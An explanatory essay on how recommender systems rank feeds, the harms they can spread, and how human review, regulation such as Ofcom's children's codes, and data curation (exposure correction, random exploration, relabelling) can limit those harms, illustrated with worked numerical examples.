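# Human oversight and data curation as safeguards against harms from recommender systems

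## How recommender systems work and where people can intervene

A recommender system selects and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond. Such systems fill social media feeds, pick the next video on YouTube, arrange the films on Netflix's home page and suggest products on Amazon. Amazon deployed the first widely known one at scale in the late 1990s and Netflix followed in 2000, but social media companies made them central only in the 2010s, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Any large service holds far more than a person could look through, so it has to select what to show. But these systems also bring people violent, false or distressing material that they never searched for, and a company has much more freedom over what it recommends than over what it returns for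 a search term.

Proposals for limiting that harm rely heavily on people. Human oversight means monitoring by people with the knowledge and authority to correct, override or stop the system. Data curation means choosing, cleaning, labelling, weighting and excluding the data a recommender learns from. How much either can achieve depends on where in the process people apply it.

### From logged behaviour to a ranked feed

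Recommender systems log every tap, pause and skip. Clicks, likes and time spent watching are engagement signals, meaning recorded behaviour that the system uses as evidence of interest. Narayanan estimated for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

Engineers train a model on these logs to estimate how likely a given user is to like, reply to or share a given post. The model bases its estimate on how people who have behaved like this user responded to similar posts. A common technique represents users and posts as points in a space of several hundred dimensions (an embedding), where a shorter distance means a more likely match. The data matter more here than the model's design. Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What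 Does It Tell Us?* that two models of different design trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than two models of the same design trained on different data.

No service can run such a model on every post for every user without keeping people waiting, so a simpler, faster step first gathers candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced this step through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in September 2025. Each time a user opens the For You timeline, the system collects about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and accounts they don't. A post left out at this step cannot appear, however well it would have scored. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), by two TikTok data teams, describes a weakness in the usual way of gathering candidates. That method represents a user as a single point and fetches the nearest items, so a person with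 two unrelated interests may be placed between them, close to items that match neither. The teams' replacement generates several points per user. TikTok judged this change by engagement too, and after two launches for one type of content it measured about 4.1% more engagement with that content and about 0.01% more overall.

Filters then discard some candidates. In X's 2025 code, these include duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours. The model scores what remains, and a further set of rules changes the order. Without such rules, a user who often responds to one account would get a feed made up almost entirely of that account, so X lowers the scores of repeated authors. It also lowers the scores of replies and of posts from accounts the user does not follow. By default, the 2025 code multiplies the score by 0.75 for each of these two reductions, so a reply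 from an account the user does not follow keeps about 56% of the score the model gave it. Software then adds advertisements and other modules, and the user's reactions to the resulting feed go back into the log. This creates a feedback loop in which recommendations shape users' behaviour and so bias the data used for later recommendations.

### The scoring rule

The usual score is a weighted sum of predicted actions:

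score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

The model behind X's feed predicts 15 user actions, according to the description published with the feed's rewritten code (X, 2026). Likes, replies, reposts and shares carry positive weights, while blocking or muting the author and reporting the post carry negative ones. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score, introduced in 2018, had the same form but also adjusted for how close the user was to the person posting.

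Suppose a system predicts only three actions, and weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a report at −20. One post offers gardening tips and another insults the people of a neighbouring town.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score with reply weight 10 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening tips | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Insult | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

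The insult scores 0.04 × 1 + 0.03 × 10 − 0.004 × 20 = 0.26 and ranks first, although users are four times as likely to report it as the gardening tips and less than half as likely to like it. If an engineer cuts the reply weight from 10 to 2, the gardening tips rank first instead; the order reverses at a weight of 6. The posts and the model's predictions stay the same, and the data don't determine which weight is correct.

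Real weights can be more lopsided than these. Bekavac and Mayer cite an analysis of Twitter's 2023 release in which a reply counted as much as 27 likes, and a reply that the post's author responded to counted as much as 150. The 2025 code contains 30 weights, but all are set to zero by default, and X keeps the values it uses secret.

The choice of which actions to predict matters as much as the weights. In a 2023 piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan noted that Twitter's published formula seemed to leave out dwelling, or pausing on a post while scrolling. He approved of the omission because people pause over trashy material they would never share. Dwelling is now on X's list of predicted actions. X also says it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system, but somebody still has to set the weights, and its description still includes separate adjustments for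 repeated authors and for strangers' posts. Machine learning now makes many of the small decisions about what interests users, while people still make a few large ones about what the service should reward.

### What can go wrong

Some items are harmful in themselves, such as illegal material or a video that encourages self-harm. Recommenders add to the harm by showing these items to users before anyone takes them down. *User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds*, by Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, reports that YouTube removed about 7.1 million videos for child-safety violations between July and September 2025. The paper also cites an audit in which more than 70% of moderation decisions on YouTube and Pinterest came over 30 days after the content appeared. A ranking model can spread content widely in that time.

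Repeated exposure to distressing themes works differently, because each item may be within the rules. If a person recovering from an eating disorder lingers on one dieting video, the system records interest and recommends more. A reviewer would have no reason to object to any of those videos, and most viewers could watch them without trouble, but Li and colleagues point out that such material can trigger or worsen symptoms in people who are already ill.

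The standard example of a recommender system promoting misinformation and hostility is the score Facebook introduced in 2018 to rank posts. The company said it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. In 2019 it realised that viral posts were much more likely than others to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that outrage and division also gained reach. He attributes such outcomes to both ranking and human behaviour, which seems right, since the formula rewarded the comments and reshares that people made.

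Compulsive use is harder to trace to a single event, but YouTube's change of ranking target in 2012 shows where the incentive to encourage it comes from. YouTube had ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, which filled the site with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. To get rid of these, it switched to ranking by expected watch time. Watch time is a better measure of interest than clicks, but it also rises when someone who meant to watch one video keeps watching until two in the morning. The logs do not distinguish that person from a contented viewer or show how common the problem is.

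Sellers and creators can also suffer when a service distributes visibility unfairly. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from accounts that paid for a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The actual gain in audience could have been smaller or larger than these multipliers, because reach also depends on how users respond to what they see and how the system responds to them. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute piece notes that only Twitter could have measured the gain. Bekavac and Mayer found that the explicit multipliers no longer ran in the 2025 code. The ranking model still used the checkmark as an input, but outsiders cannot determine how much it influenced the ranking.

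### Five places where people can act

People can first intervene when they decide **what data the system collects**. A company may choose not to record pauses, or to drop the records of children. Leaving out a sensitive field does less than one might expect. Netflix does not ask its customers about race, but some Black users complained that it showed them thumbnails of minor Black characters, and Narayanan explains that a model can reconstruct something close to race from viewing histories alone. Some faults also arise after collection. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) draws on an established list of seven sources of bias. Three arise with the data: past inequality, missing groups and poor measurement. The other four arise when engineers build, evaluate and deploy the model.

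People can next intervene in **the labels and the score**. Raters score sample items so that a model can learn to score the rest, and in effect they decide what "spam" or "low quality" will mean. Increasingly, another model does the labelling. X's 2025 code can attach 13 annotations from Grok, the company's language model, to each post, including labels for gore, spam and violence, and can remove posts based on some of them. This feature is off by default, and Bekavac and Mayer found no definitions of the labels in the release. People also decide whether the score should reward users' behaviour or their stated preferences, which can differ. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for them. Ranking by stated preferences reduced angry and partisan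 content but risked reinforcing echo chambers.

Most people picture intervention as **review of particular items**, in which a reviewer decides whether an item breaks a rule or may be recommended. Besides removal, an eligibility rule can bar an item from recommendation while leaving it available on the service, and demotion can lower its rank. The effect of a demotion is hard to predict. In a simulation that Narayanan ran for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a 10% cut in the chance that users saw a post barely affected its spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold because the post stopped passing from person to person. The numbers apply only to his simplified network, but in general a mild penalty may do nothing while a slightly stronger one may amount to removal.

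Staff can also **monitor the running system**. They compare versions of the ranking on different groups of users, track complaints and the spread of particular kinds of content, and can in principle reverse a change. Facebook made its 2019 discovery this way, a year after introducing the score. Narayanan doubts that engineers have much control over their systems' effects even when they can see them. Still, within a company, only monitoring is likely to reveal a harm that no single post contains.

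Finally, **outside researchers, auditors and regulators can inspect** what the company has built, and European Union law now gives some of them rights of access. How much they can learn depends on what they are given. Bekavac and Mayer read a repository of roughly 615,000 lines and identified 13 points at which running code depended on something that X had not released. The missing items included the ranking models, the working weights and the criteria behind the Grok labels, so an auditor could establish that a mechanism existed but seldom how strongly it acted.

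### In, on and over the loop

Oversight also varies by how directly a person is involved in individual decisions. A person **in the loop** takes part in each decision, as when an editor approves each video before a children's service may recommend it. The phrase "human in the loop" also covers raters, whose judgements the system learns from. A person **on the loop** lets the system run and handles exceptions, such as a post that a classifier cannot categorise or a video whose audience has jumped overnight. A person **over the loop** sets the goals and judges the aggregate results. That person decides how much a reply should count in the ranking and how much harmful material to tolerate, and can refuse to launch a new ranking.

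People cannot approve every ranking decision (in the loop), because opening X's feed once involves 1,700 candidates. Approving individual items is more feasible than this figure suggests, since one decision about a video covers every later showing of it. But a reviewer who sees only individual videos cannot tell when a user's feed shows a run of dieting videos. Addressing this requires an alert when one theme fills a user's feed (on the loop) or a limit on repetition built into the ranking (over the loop).

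Aggregate control, by contrast, can miss rare but severe harms. If 0.01% of the videos a service recommends are harmful, the average looks excellent, but those videos may include footage of child abuse that a human reviewer would have stopped at once. Control through goals also relies on weak predictions. Users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with slightly over 5% on TikTok, according to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Because the systems predict crowds accurately but individuals poorly, a manager who adjusts a weight can expect a fairly consistent shift in the overall mix without knowing how it will affect any given person's feed.

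### Exposure and effect

Most evidence about safeguards concerns exposure, meaning how often users are shown a given kind of item. Li and colleagues measure it as the share of videos in a set of recommendations that are harmful. They built automated accounts that behaved like YouTube viewers, gave them viewing histories with 0%, 25% or 50% harmful videos, and had them watch through 30 rounds of recommendations. For some accounts, a program on the user's side moved harmful videos to the bottom of the list before the account chose what to watch. For others, it replaced them with harmless ones. A comparison group received neither treatment. Each of the 18 combinations of history, treatment and page had 1,000 accounts.

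Moving harmful videos down worked best. In one comparison, the harmful share of recommendations rose by 0.6 percentage points without the program and fell by 0.9 points with it. The researchers measured YouTube's recommendations before the program reordered them, so the result means that changed viewing had altered what YouTube later suggested. The benefit appeared mainly on the home page and much less in the queue of videos that follows the one playing. This is good evidence about exposure, to the extent that the researchers' classifiers recognise harm correctly. It is not evidence about wellbeing, because the study used automated accounts rather than people.

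The percentage of harmful videos in a feed can also be a misleading measure of exposure. If 5% of the videos are harmful and a user watches 100, the user sees five harmful videos. If the percentage falls to 4% but the improved feed leads the user to watch 200, the user sees eight.

Effect is the resulting change in people's mood, beliefs, sleep or conduct. Exposure can fall without any such change, because the user may find the same material through search or on another service, or because the videos that disappeared may not have been harming that user. An intervention can also have an effect without reducing exposure. For example, a warning label may help people recognise a false claim even if the claim keeps its place in the feed. To measure effects, researchers have to study people, preferably by changing the feeds of a randomly chosen group and leaving the others' feeds unchanged.

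The distinction between reducing exposure and improving viewers' health matters more for some harms than for others. When a service stops recommending footage of child abuse, it achieves something even if no viewer's health improves, because the footage should not circulate and the child in it has a separate interest in stopping its spread. For distressing themes and compulsive use, lower exposure is only a proxy for better health, so a safeguard that reduces exposure still needs to be tested for its effect on health.

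## The case for human review of what is recommended

Supporters of human review want a person to decide whether a service may recommend an item, at least for some items. They argue that people understand context that models miss. They also argue that a service chooses to distribute what it recommends, so it should hold those items to a stricter standard than material it merely stores. Neither argument requires people to review everything on the service. Most review methods try to use a small number of human decisions to govern a large number of views.

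Whether an item is harmful often depends on its context. A photograph of scars may come from somebody describing recovery from self-harm or from somebody encouraging it. Footage of a beating may be posted by the attacker to boast or by the victim's family as evidence. A model can learn many such distinctions from examples, but it is more likely to make mistakes when the slang is new or the meaning depends on a recent local event. In October 2026 Ofcom, the United Kingdom's communications regulator, recommended stronger protection for children from content that shames particular body types and content that glamorises or romanticises depression. Both raise this difficulty, since a song about despair, for example, does not necessarily romanticise it. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Ofcom Issues First Statutory Report On Child Safety* (2026), warned businesses that such harms can depend on context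 and may require more human moderation. The warning is a law firm's expectation rather than a measurement of how well reviewers perform. But part of the case for human review holds even if models become more accurate than reviewers, because people still have to decide what counts as glamorising depression before a model can apply that standard.

A recommender has to choose what to show. It fills each place in a feed with one video out of thousands, and the viewer has usually not asked for it. Ofcom's research on British adults, which Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* summarises, found that people often came across graphic violence, self-harm material and similar content unintentionally, through personalised feeds, recommendations and comments. The same people wanted to keep the choice to engage with content they considered important. A service can preserve that choice and reduce unwanted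 exposure if it leaves such content where a determined user can find it but does not recommend it to everybody else.

This reasoning is weaker on services where nearly all viewing starts in the feed. A creator whose videos the service will not recommend may have hardly any audience left there, even though the videos are still online. The stricter standard is easier to justify where search, links and the creator's own page bring in a substantial share of viewers, and where the creator learns of the decision and can appeal.

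### Eligibility rules

An eligibility rule is the most direct way to apply the stricter standard. Staff define the class of material the rule covers, and software or a reviewer labels the items in it. The system removes labelled items before ranking the rest, so they are not recommended even if their predicted engagement is high. If they were only demoted, sufficiently popular items could still rank highly.

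British rules for children separate hosting from recommending in this way. Ofcom (2026) explains that, under the Online Safety Act 2023, services must not make pornography or material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders available to under-18s at all. They must not push other harmful material, such as violent or abusive posts and dangerous challenges, to children in their feeds. Ofcom's April 2025 code applies this second rule to recommender systems. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes final guidance on protecting children under Online Safety Act 2023* reports that any provider with a recommender system and a medium or high risk of harmful content must configure its algorithms to filter that content out of children's feeds.

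Filtering begins before anyone has decided whether an item breaks a rule. According to Lazarus's (2026) summary of the code, services should remove *potential* suicide, self-harm, eating disorder and pornographic content from children's feeds, and should either remove potential violent or abusive content or make it less prominent. Declining to recommend a post to a 13-year-old on suspicion is easier to defend than deleting it on suspicion, which few people would accept. Adults can still see the post, and a mistake only reduces its author's reach. Software has to do most of this filtering, while people write the definitions, decide doubtful cases and hear appeals.

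Ofcom reported in October 2026 that most children said they had seen harmful content online within a four-week period, and that it had found no significant change in the nine months after the children's duties began in July 2025. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom called this "concerning". But as Lewis Silkin describe it, the measure counts children who encountered at least one harmful item, so a child who saw twenty a month before the rules and two a month afterwards counts the same both times. The largest services may also have been slow to comply. In May 2026 Ofcom (2026) stepped up its scrutiny of TikTok and YouTube because they had failed to set out how they would make their recommender feeds safe for children.

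### From raters to a classifier to demotion

Reviewers who judge one item at a time cannot keep up with uploads, so a service can also employ people to teach a model what to demote. Staff first write guidelines that describe, for example, misleading health advice, with examples of what does and does not qualify. Several raters then score each of a few thousand sample videos between 0 and 1, and the service averages their scores to reduce the effect of any one person's mistakes. Engineers train a classifier to predict that average from a video's images, speech, title and other features. The classifier scores every video on the service, and the ranking formula demotes those whose scores indicate likely harm. Raters keep scoring new samples because topics change and engineers need to find the classifier's errors. YouTube adopted this method in 2019 to recommend fewer videos that came close to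 breaking its rules.

The demotion itself can be a simple multiplication:

adjusted score = engagement score × (1 − penalty × predicted harm)

In the earlier example of a scoring rule, an insulting post scored 0.26 and outranked a post of gardening tips, which scored 0.18. Suppose a classifier trained on raters' judgements predicts harm of 0.9 for the insult and 0.02 for the tips, and the service sets the penalty at 0.5. The insult's score falls to 0.26 × 0.55 = 0.143, while the tips fall only to 0.178 and now rank first. The raters' judgements allow the service to target hostility specifically. An engineer could also have reversed the order by cutting the weight on replies, but that would have lowered the score of every post that people like to answer, including harmless arguments about football.

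In this way, a few thousand human scores, and the errors in them, can affect the ranking of millions of videos. If the raters all come from one country, the classifier will apply that country's idea of an insult everywhere. Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when harmful videos are rare. Suppose a service receives a million new videos a day, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful. A classifier that flags 90% of the harmful videos and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 4,500 harmful videos and 19,900 harmless ones. More than four in five of the flagged videos are harmless. The service could hardly justify deleting them all, so it has reason to demote flagged videos only mildly, or to have a person check them before it does anything more severe.

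### Review once a video becomes popular

If a small share of videos receives most of the views, reviewers can concentrate on that share. Under a view-threshold rule, the service lets a new video circulate and sends it to a reviewer once its views pass a set number. It may set several thresholds, with a more experienced reviewer at each.

Suppose the day's million videos on the same imaginary service eventually collect a billion views, and the most popular 1%, or 10,000 videos, receive 80% of them. Harmful videos are equally common among popular and unpopular videos, and within each group they get as many views on average as the others. Then 50 of the popular videos are harmful and together collect 4 million views, while the other 4,950 harmful videos share 1 million. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful videos in the popular group before the views accumulate, they stop 40 videos and prevent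 3.2 million views. Views of harmful videos fall by 64% (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), although the reviewers have stopped fewer than 1% of the harmful videos.

That figure assumes that harmful views are as concentrated as views in general. If extreme material circulates mainly in small circles, so that popular videos account for only 40% of harmful views, the reduction is 32%. The calculation also assumes that the harmful videos reviewers miss are no more popular than the ones they catch, which may be optimistic, since a video that fools a reviewer may also fool viewers. When reviewers do catch harmful videos, it treats the videos recommended in their place as harmless. The 80% catch rate is invented, and real reviewers may do better or worse.

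The assumption about timing is the least realistic. Nobody knows for certain which videos will become popular until people have started watching them, so some views always come before the review. If *f* is the share of a harmful video's eventual views that accumulate before the reviewer decides, then

reduction in harmful views = 0.8 × 0.8 × (1 − *f*)

Popular videos in the example average 80,000 views. For a harmful video with that average audience, the delay has the following effect.

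| Views before the decision | Share of eventual views (*f*) | Reduction in harmful views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 64% |
| 8,000 | 10% | 57.6% |
| 28,000 | 35% | 41.6% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 32% |

The second row corresponds to a threshold of 8,000 views and an instant decision. The third adds the 20,000 views that the video gains while it waits for a reviewer, so in this example the queue causes more harm than the threshold.

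A lower threshold reduces *f* but gives reviewers more videos to check. The 990,000 less popular videos share 200 million views, so at most 25,000 of them could reach 8,000 views each, but as many as 250,000 could reach 800. The service can make better use of the same staff by reviewing the videos with the fastest-growing audiences first, since a video that has gone from 100 views to 2,000 in ten minutes is more urgent than one that took a month to reach 8,000. It can also stop recommending a video while it awaits review. That keeps *f* at 10% in the example, but it interrupts harmless videos just as their audiences start to grow quickly.

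Reviewing content by popularity suits harms that grow with audience size, such as a false rumour about an election or a dangerous challenge that children copy. It does not help a person whose feed fills with dieting videos that each have a modest audience and break no rule.

### Editors who override the ranking

In news, the most important story may not be the one readers are most likely to open. A plan to close a hospital ward may attract fewer clicks than a celebrity's divorce. Editors can fix a story at the top for every reader, remove one when the facts change, or give each article an importance score that the system combines with predicted interest. Suppose the system predicts interest of 0.2 in the ward and 0.6 in the divorce, while editors rate their importance at 0.9 and 0.1. With equal weights, the ward scores 0.55 and the divorce 0.35, so the ward ranks first. Newsrooms can do this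 because they publish few enough articles for an editor to consider each one. Editorial input is justified because engagement signals record what readers responded to, which is at best an indirect guide to what they would want to have known.

Editorial control can also serve the interests of whoever controls the editors. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require services to set up mechanisms for manual intervention and user choice, and to give prominence to information in line with "mainstream" values in places such as home screens, trending searches and rankings. Staff may use the same controls to demote a dangerous rumour and to promote an official announcement. The case for editorial override therefore depends on who appoints the editors, what instructions they receive and whether outsiders can find out what they changed.

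### Emergency teams

Ordinary review can fail when events move faster than reviewers can work through their queue. Turner, in *Tech Platforms Face New Ofcom Demands to Block Harmful Content*, gives the example of the violent riots that followed the Southport murders in 2024, and notes that recommender systems can worsen the rapid spread of illegal content. A team with authority over the whole service could respond by suspending a trending list, lowering the threshold for review or demoting unverified claims about a suspect until the facts were known.

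Ofcom now asks services to prepare for such events. Its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK that is highly likely to have caused, or resulted from, a significant increase in relevant illegal content or content harmful to children. The threat may be local, and an event abroad can qualify if it endangers the public in the UK. The measures apply to large services with a medium risk of harms such as terrorism, hate, threats and foreign interference, and to services of any size with a high risk of them. Parallel measures cover abuse, hate and violent content on services that children are likely to use.

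A provider first writes an internal protocol that includes indicators for recognising a crisis. If it concludes that a crisis is under way or likely, it deploys, as soon as reasonably practicable, a temporary team from different parts of the company. Large services also open a dedicated channel for law enforcement to contact them. Afterwards the provider analyses how well the protocol worked and records its key decisions. Ofcom argued that companies without such a plan may lose time identifying the crisis and assembling staff, and that their usual moderation may not be sufficient in a crisis. It judged the measures proportionate to the risk and compatible with privacy duties, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026).

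The measures came into force on 2 November 2026, too recently for there to be evidence of their effect. Reed Smith note that providers need not publish their protocols, so outsiders may learn little about them, although Ofcom can request the analysis that follows a crisis. Providers may also meet their legal duties in other ways, but Ofcom treats providers that follow the codes as compliant with the duties the codes cover.

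### Withholding items until review

Ofcom proposed in June 2025 that platforms should not recommend an item with indicators that it might be illegal "unless and until" a review had taken place, according to Turner. The law firm Bates Wells reported Ofcom's position that the consultation created no new duties and would help providers understand their existing ones.

Under ordinary moderation, a suspicious video keeps circulating until someone decides against it, and each hour in the queue adds to *f*. Ofcom's proposal would stop the video circulating until someone decides in its favour, so delay would deprive the poster of an audience instead of exposing viewers to possible harm. Reviewing only flagged videos is also manageable, whereas reviewing every video is not. At two minutes each, the 24,400 videos flagged in the earlier example would take about 810 hours a day, or roughly 100 eight-hour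 shifts. Reviewing all one million videos would take more than 4,000 shifts.

Ofcom published its final decision on 16 November 2026, after a consultation that had closed in October 2025. Among its protections for children, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) says that certain services should take action to remove illegal content from "children's recommender feeds". It mentions no equivalent for adults' feeds, but it lists only examples of its measures for all users. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* describes a requirement to take more precautions before recommending content to children, so some checking still happens before distribution. Parliament has yet to approve the package, and CNA's *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material* reports that Ofcom expects it to take effect from early 2027.

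Livestreams are a harder case, because the service has no finished item to withhold and the harm may happen while people watch. Ofcom had therefore also proposed that platforms with livestreaming keep human moderators available at all times, but it dropped that plan from the final package. LBC's *Ofcom scraps plans to require platforms to have human moderators for livestreams* reports that the regulator was "uncertain" whether the measure would be effective, and that it had reconsidered its livestreaming plans because of consultation responses and the government's plan to keep under-16s off some social media. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a charity set up after a 14-year-old's suicide, called the decision "astonishing" given the risk that abusers will groom children on livestreams. Ofcom kept its plan for platforms to let users report imminent physical harm on a stream.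 Ofcom's doubts are a reason not to take the value of live moderators for granted, though they are not evidence that live moderators fail.

### Delay and over-restriction

Delay matters most for posts that lose their value quickly. During a riot, an eyewitness's video may be violent enough to be flagged and may also be the best available evidence of what the police or the crowd did. If a reviewer clears it two days later, the public has lost most of the benefit. A hold applies only to recommendation of flagged items, so people can still reach the video through search or a link. On a service like X, however, the ranked feed also carries posts from accounts the user follows, so a hold could hide the video from people who chose to hear from its author, unless the service exempts posts from followed accounts. Reviewers can shorten the delay by taking fast-growing and newsworthy items first.

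The objection about over-restriction is that services will hold back a great deal of lawful speech. In the worked example they would, since the classifier flags 19,900 harmless videos a day, but human reviewers can correct many of these mistakes. If reviewers clear 95% of the harmless videos, 18,905 can be recommended and 995 remain barred. But if they recognise 80% of the harmful videos, they will also release 900 of the 4,500 that the classifier had caught. A service that cared only about avoiding harm might prefer to leave every flag in place, so the case for adding human review at this point rests largely on fairness to the people who post.

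According to Reed Smith, Ofcom's updated code on hash matching includes expectations for managing false positives and for an appropriate level of human review of what the software detects. Hash matching, a related measure, compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Human review is most useful where the indicators are ambiguous, and it is not always an improvement. The Society for Computers & Law points out that when an upload matches a known image of child sexual abuse, the software can block it without requiring a reviewer to look at the image.

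Incentives are harder to fix. A company that risks a penalty for recommending an illegal item, but none for delaying a lawful one, has reason to flag broadly and review slowly, and a hold without a deadline can become a ban that nobody decided to impose. A deadline for each review, notice to the person who posted the item and a right of appeal would all counteract this. A narrower rule also helps. If a hold applies only to children's feeds, adults can still receive the eyewitness's video while a reviewer decides whether to recommend it to a child.

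## The case for curating the data

The main argument for curating data is that it affects more recommendations than barring individual videos does. If a reviewer bars a dieting video from recommendation, the model still predicts that the same viewers want dieting videos, and it will rank the next one just as highly. Engineers who correct the data behind that prediction change every later recommendation, including those of videos not yet uploaded.

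Curation can also address a harm that reviewers can easily miss when they look at items one at a time. In preliminary findings in November 2026, the European Commission objected that TikTok's For You feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. According to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026), the Commission considered this harmful when the videos concern, for example, sadness, isolation or body image. A 17-year-old quoted in Harvard Gazette's *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’* described a milder case, in which she saw posts about school proms every time she refreshed her feed and wished she could see something else. The problem comes from what the system infers from its records, so engineers have reason to start by curating those records.

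### Why behaviour logs mislead

People can respond only to what a service shows them. If a log contains six times as many likes for shocking videos as for calm ones, users may prefer shocking videos, or the service may have shown them little else. People also look at the top of a feed more than the bottom, and a high number of likes encourages some of them to watch, so items that already rank highly collect more responses than equally good items further down.

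Recommender systems can quickly amplify small differences in early popularity. Suppose 20% of viewers would like each of two new videos. On the first day, a service shows each video to 100 people, and by chance the first gets 22 likes and the second 18. If the service gives the first video 900 of the next 1,000 showings and the second 100, they will get about 180 and 20 more likes. The totals will then be about 202 and 38, a ratio of more than five to one, even though viewers like the two videos equally. A model trained on these totals will favour the first video on the third day, along with new videos that resemble it.

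Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* that old logs cannot show how users would have reacted to items they never saw. More data of the same kind will not fix this. Engineers have to correct the logs for how the service selected items, or show people different items.

### Correcting for exposure

Inverse propensity weighting corrects a log by giving more weight to responses to items that users were unlikely to see. It divides each response by the probability that the service showed the item to that user:

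estimated likes if everyone saw the item = Σ (observed like ÷ probability of showing the item)

A service with 1,000 users might have the following log.

| | Calm videos | Shocking videos |
|---|---|---|
| Users who saw them | 100 | 900 |
| Observed likes | 30 | 180 |
| Probability of showing | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Estimated likes if all 1,000 users saw them | 300 | 200 |

The raw counts favour the shocking videos by six to one, but the corrected estimates favour the calm ones.

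An engineer could reach the same answer by comparing the share of viewers who liked each type, 30% against 20%. The weighting becomes useful when the service is more likely to show an item to some users than to others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 users meditate, and the service showed calm videos to 50 of them and to 50 of the other 900 users. The meditators gave 25 of the 30 likes. Their probability of seeing a calm video was 0.5, so their 25 likes count as 50. The other users had a probability of 1 in 18, so their five likes count as 90. The estimate for calm videos falls from 300 to 140, which is below the 200 for shocking videos.

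So the figure of 300 holds only if the service chose the 100 viewers at random. More generally, among users to whom engineers assign the same probability, chance must have decided who saw the item, but recommenders are designed not to leave this to chance. If the service targeted meditators through some clue that it did not log, its engineers would still calculate 300 and see no sign that the figure was wrong. The method also fails if some group had no chance of seeing the item, because there are no responses from that group to weight. It also requires knowing who saw the item, and a service usually knows which videos it delivered to a phone but is less sure which ones the user noticed.

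Small probabilities also make the estimates less reliable, even when engineers know the probabilities exactly. If the service in the original example picks videos at random, independently for each user, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its random error) is about 52 likes for the calm videos and about 5 for the shocking ones. Had the service shown calm videos to only 1% of users, ten people would have seen them and about three would have liked them. Each like would then count as 100, so one more like would move the estimate from 300 to 400, and the standard error would be about 172. Engineers can cap the weights to reduce this random error, but with a cap of 20, the three likes would count as only 60. The cap most lowers the estimates for items the service rarely showed, which are the ones the correction was supposed to help.

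### Showing some items at random

A service can avoid guessing the probability that an item was shown by filling a small share of places in its feeds with randomly chosen items and recording the responses separately. Engineers can use this exploration data for training and to check whether their corrections to the ordinary log give similar results.

Random exploration is better at correcting a model's estimates for whole categories of content than at discovering individual neglected videos, because it produces little data about each video. If a service makes 100 million recommendations a day and fills 1% of them at random from a million videos, each video gets one random showing on average, which provides almost no information about that video. But a category that makes up 0.5% of the videos gets about 5,000 showings, enough to measure a like rate of 20% to within about one percentage point.

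Choosing some items at random makes users' feeds slightly less relevant. It could also expose users to harmful items, so the random choice should draw only on items that have passed the eligibility rules. The service then learns nothing about how people respond to barred items, but it doesn't plan to recommend those anyway. A bigger limitation is that showing a calm video once at random reveals how the user reacts to that video, but not how a month of calm videos would change the user's tastes.

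### Taking harmful items out of the training data

Barring an item from recommendation does not remove its influence on the model. Suppose 2,000 people finished a video praising starvation before a reviewer barred it. Their responses stay in the log, so the model learns to recommend them the most similar videos that are still eligible.

Engineers can delete those records. The model then stops learning to favor such videos, but it doesn't learn to avoid them either, and may group the next one with ordinary fitness videos. Alternatively, engineers can keep the records and relabel them as if every viewer had rejected the video. The model will then give low scores to similar videos, including some that are only superficially similar, such as an account of recovery from anorexia.

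Either choice depends on identifying harmful items correctly. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 24,400 videos a day, of which 19,900 were harmless. That is only 2% of all harmless videos, and losing them from the training data would hardly matter if the mistakes were spread evenly, but they may not be. If the classifier mistakes accounts of recovery for encouragement, the next model will have few good responses to them to learn from and will recommend them less. Fewer people will then watch them, and the model after that will have even less evidence that anybody values them. Engineers who looked only at the latest log would conclude that the audience was small. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues called such chains "data cascades" in 2021 because small faults in data compound as later stages build on them. A person who checks a sample of the deleted records in each language and topic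 can stop the cascade at its start, with much less work than tracing it afterwards.

### Unbiased engagement is still engagement

A company could do all of this well and end up predicting more accurately what people will watch. If its scoring rule rewards watching, better data will help it find the dieting video that a particular patient is least able to stop watching. Calm videos won in the first example because the invented users liked them more. If shocking videos really do hold attention longer, a system with perfect data will predict that accurately.

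This objection is correct, and most of the case for curation holds only if engineers also change the labels, which are whatever the model learns to predict. A label can be a survey answer about whether a video was worth the time, or a press of a "not interested" button. The Twitter study described earlier found less angry content when posts were ranked by users' stated preferences.

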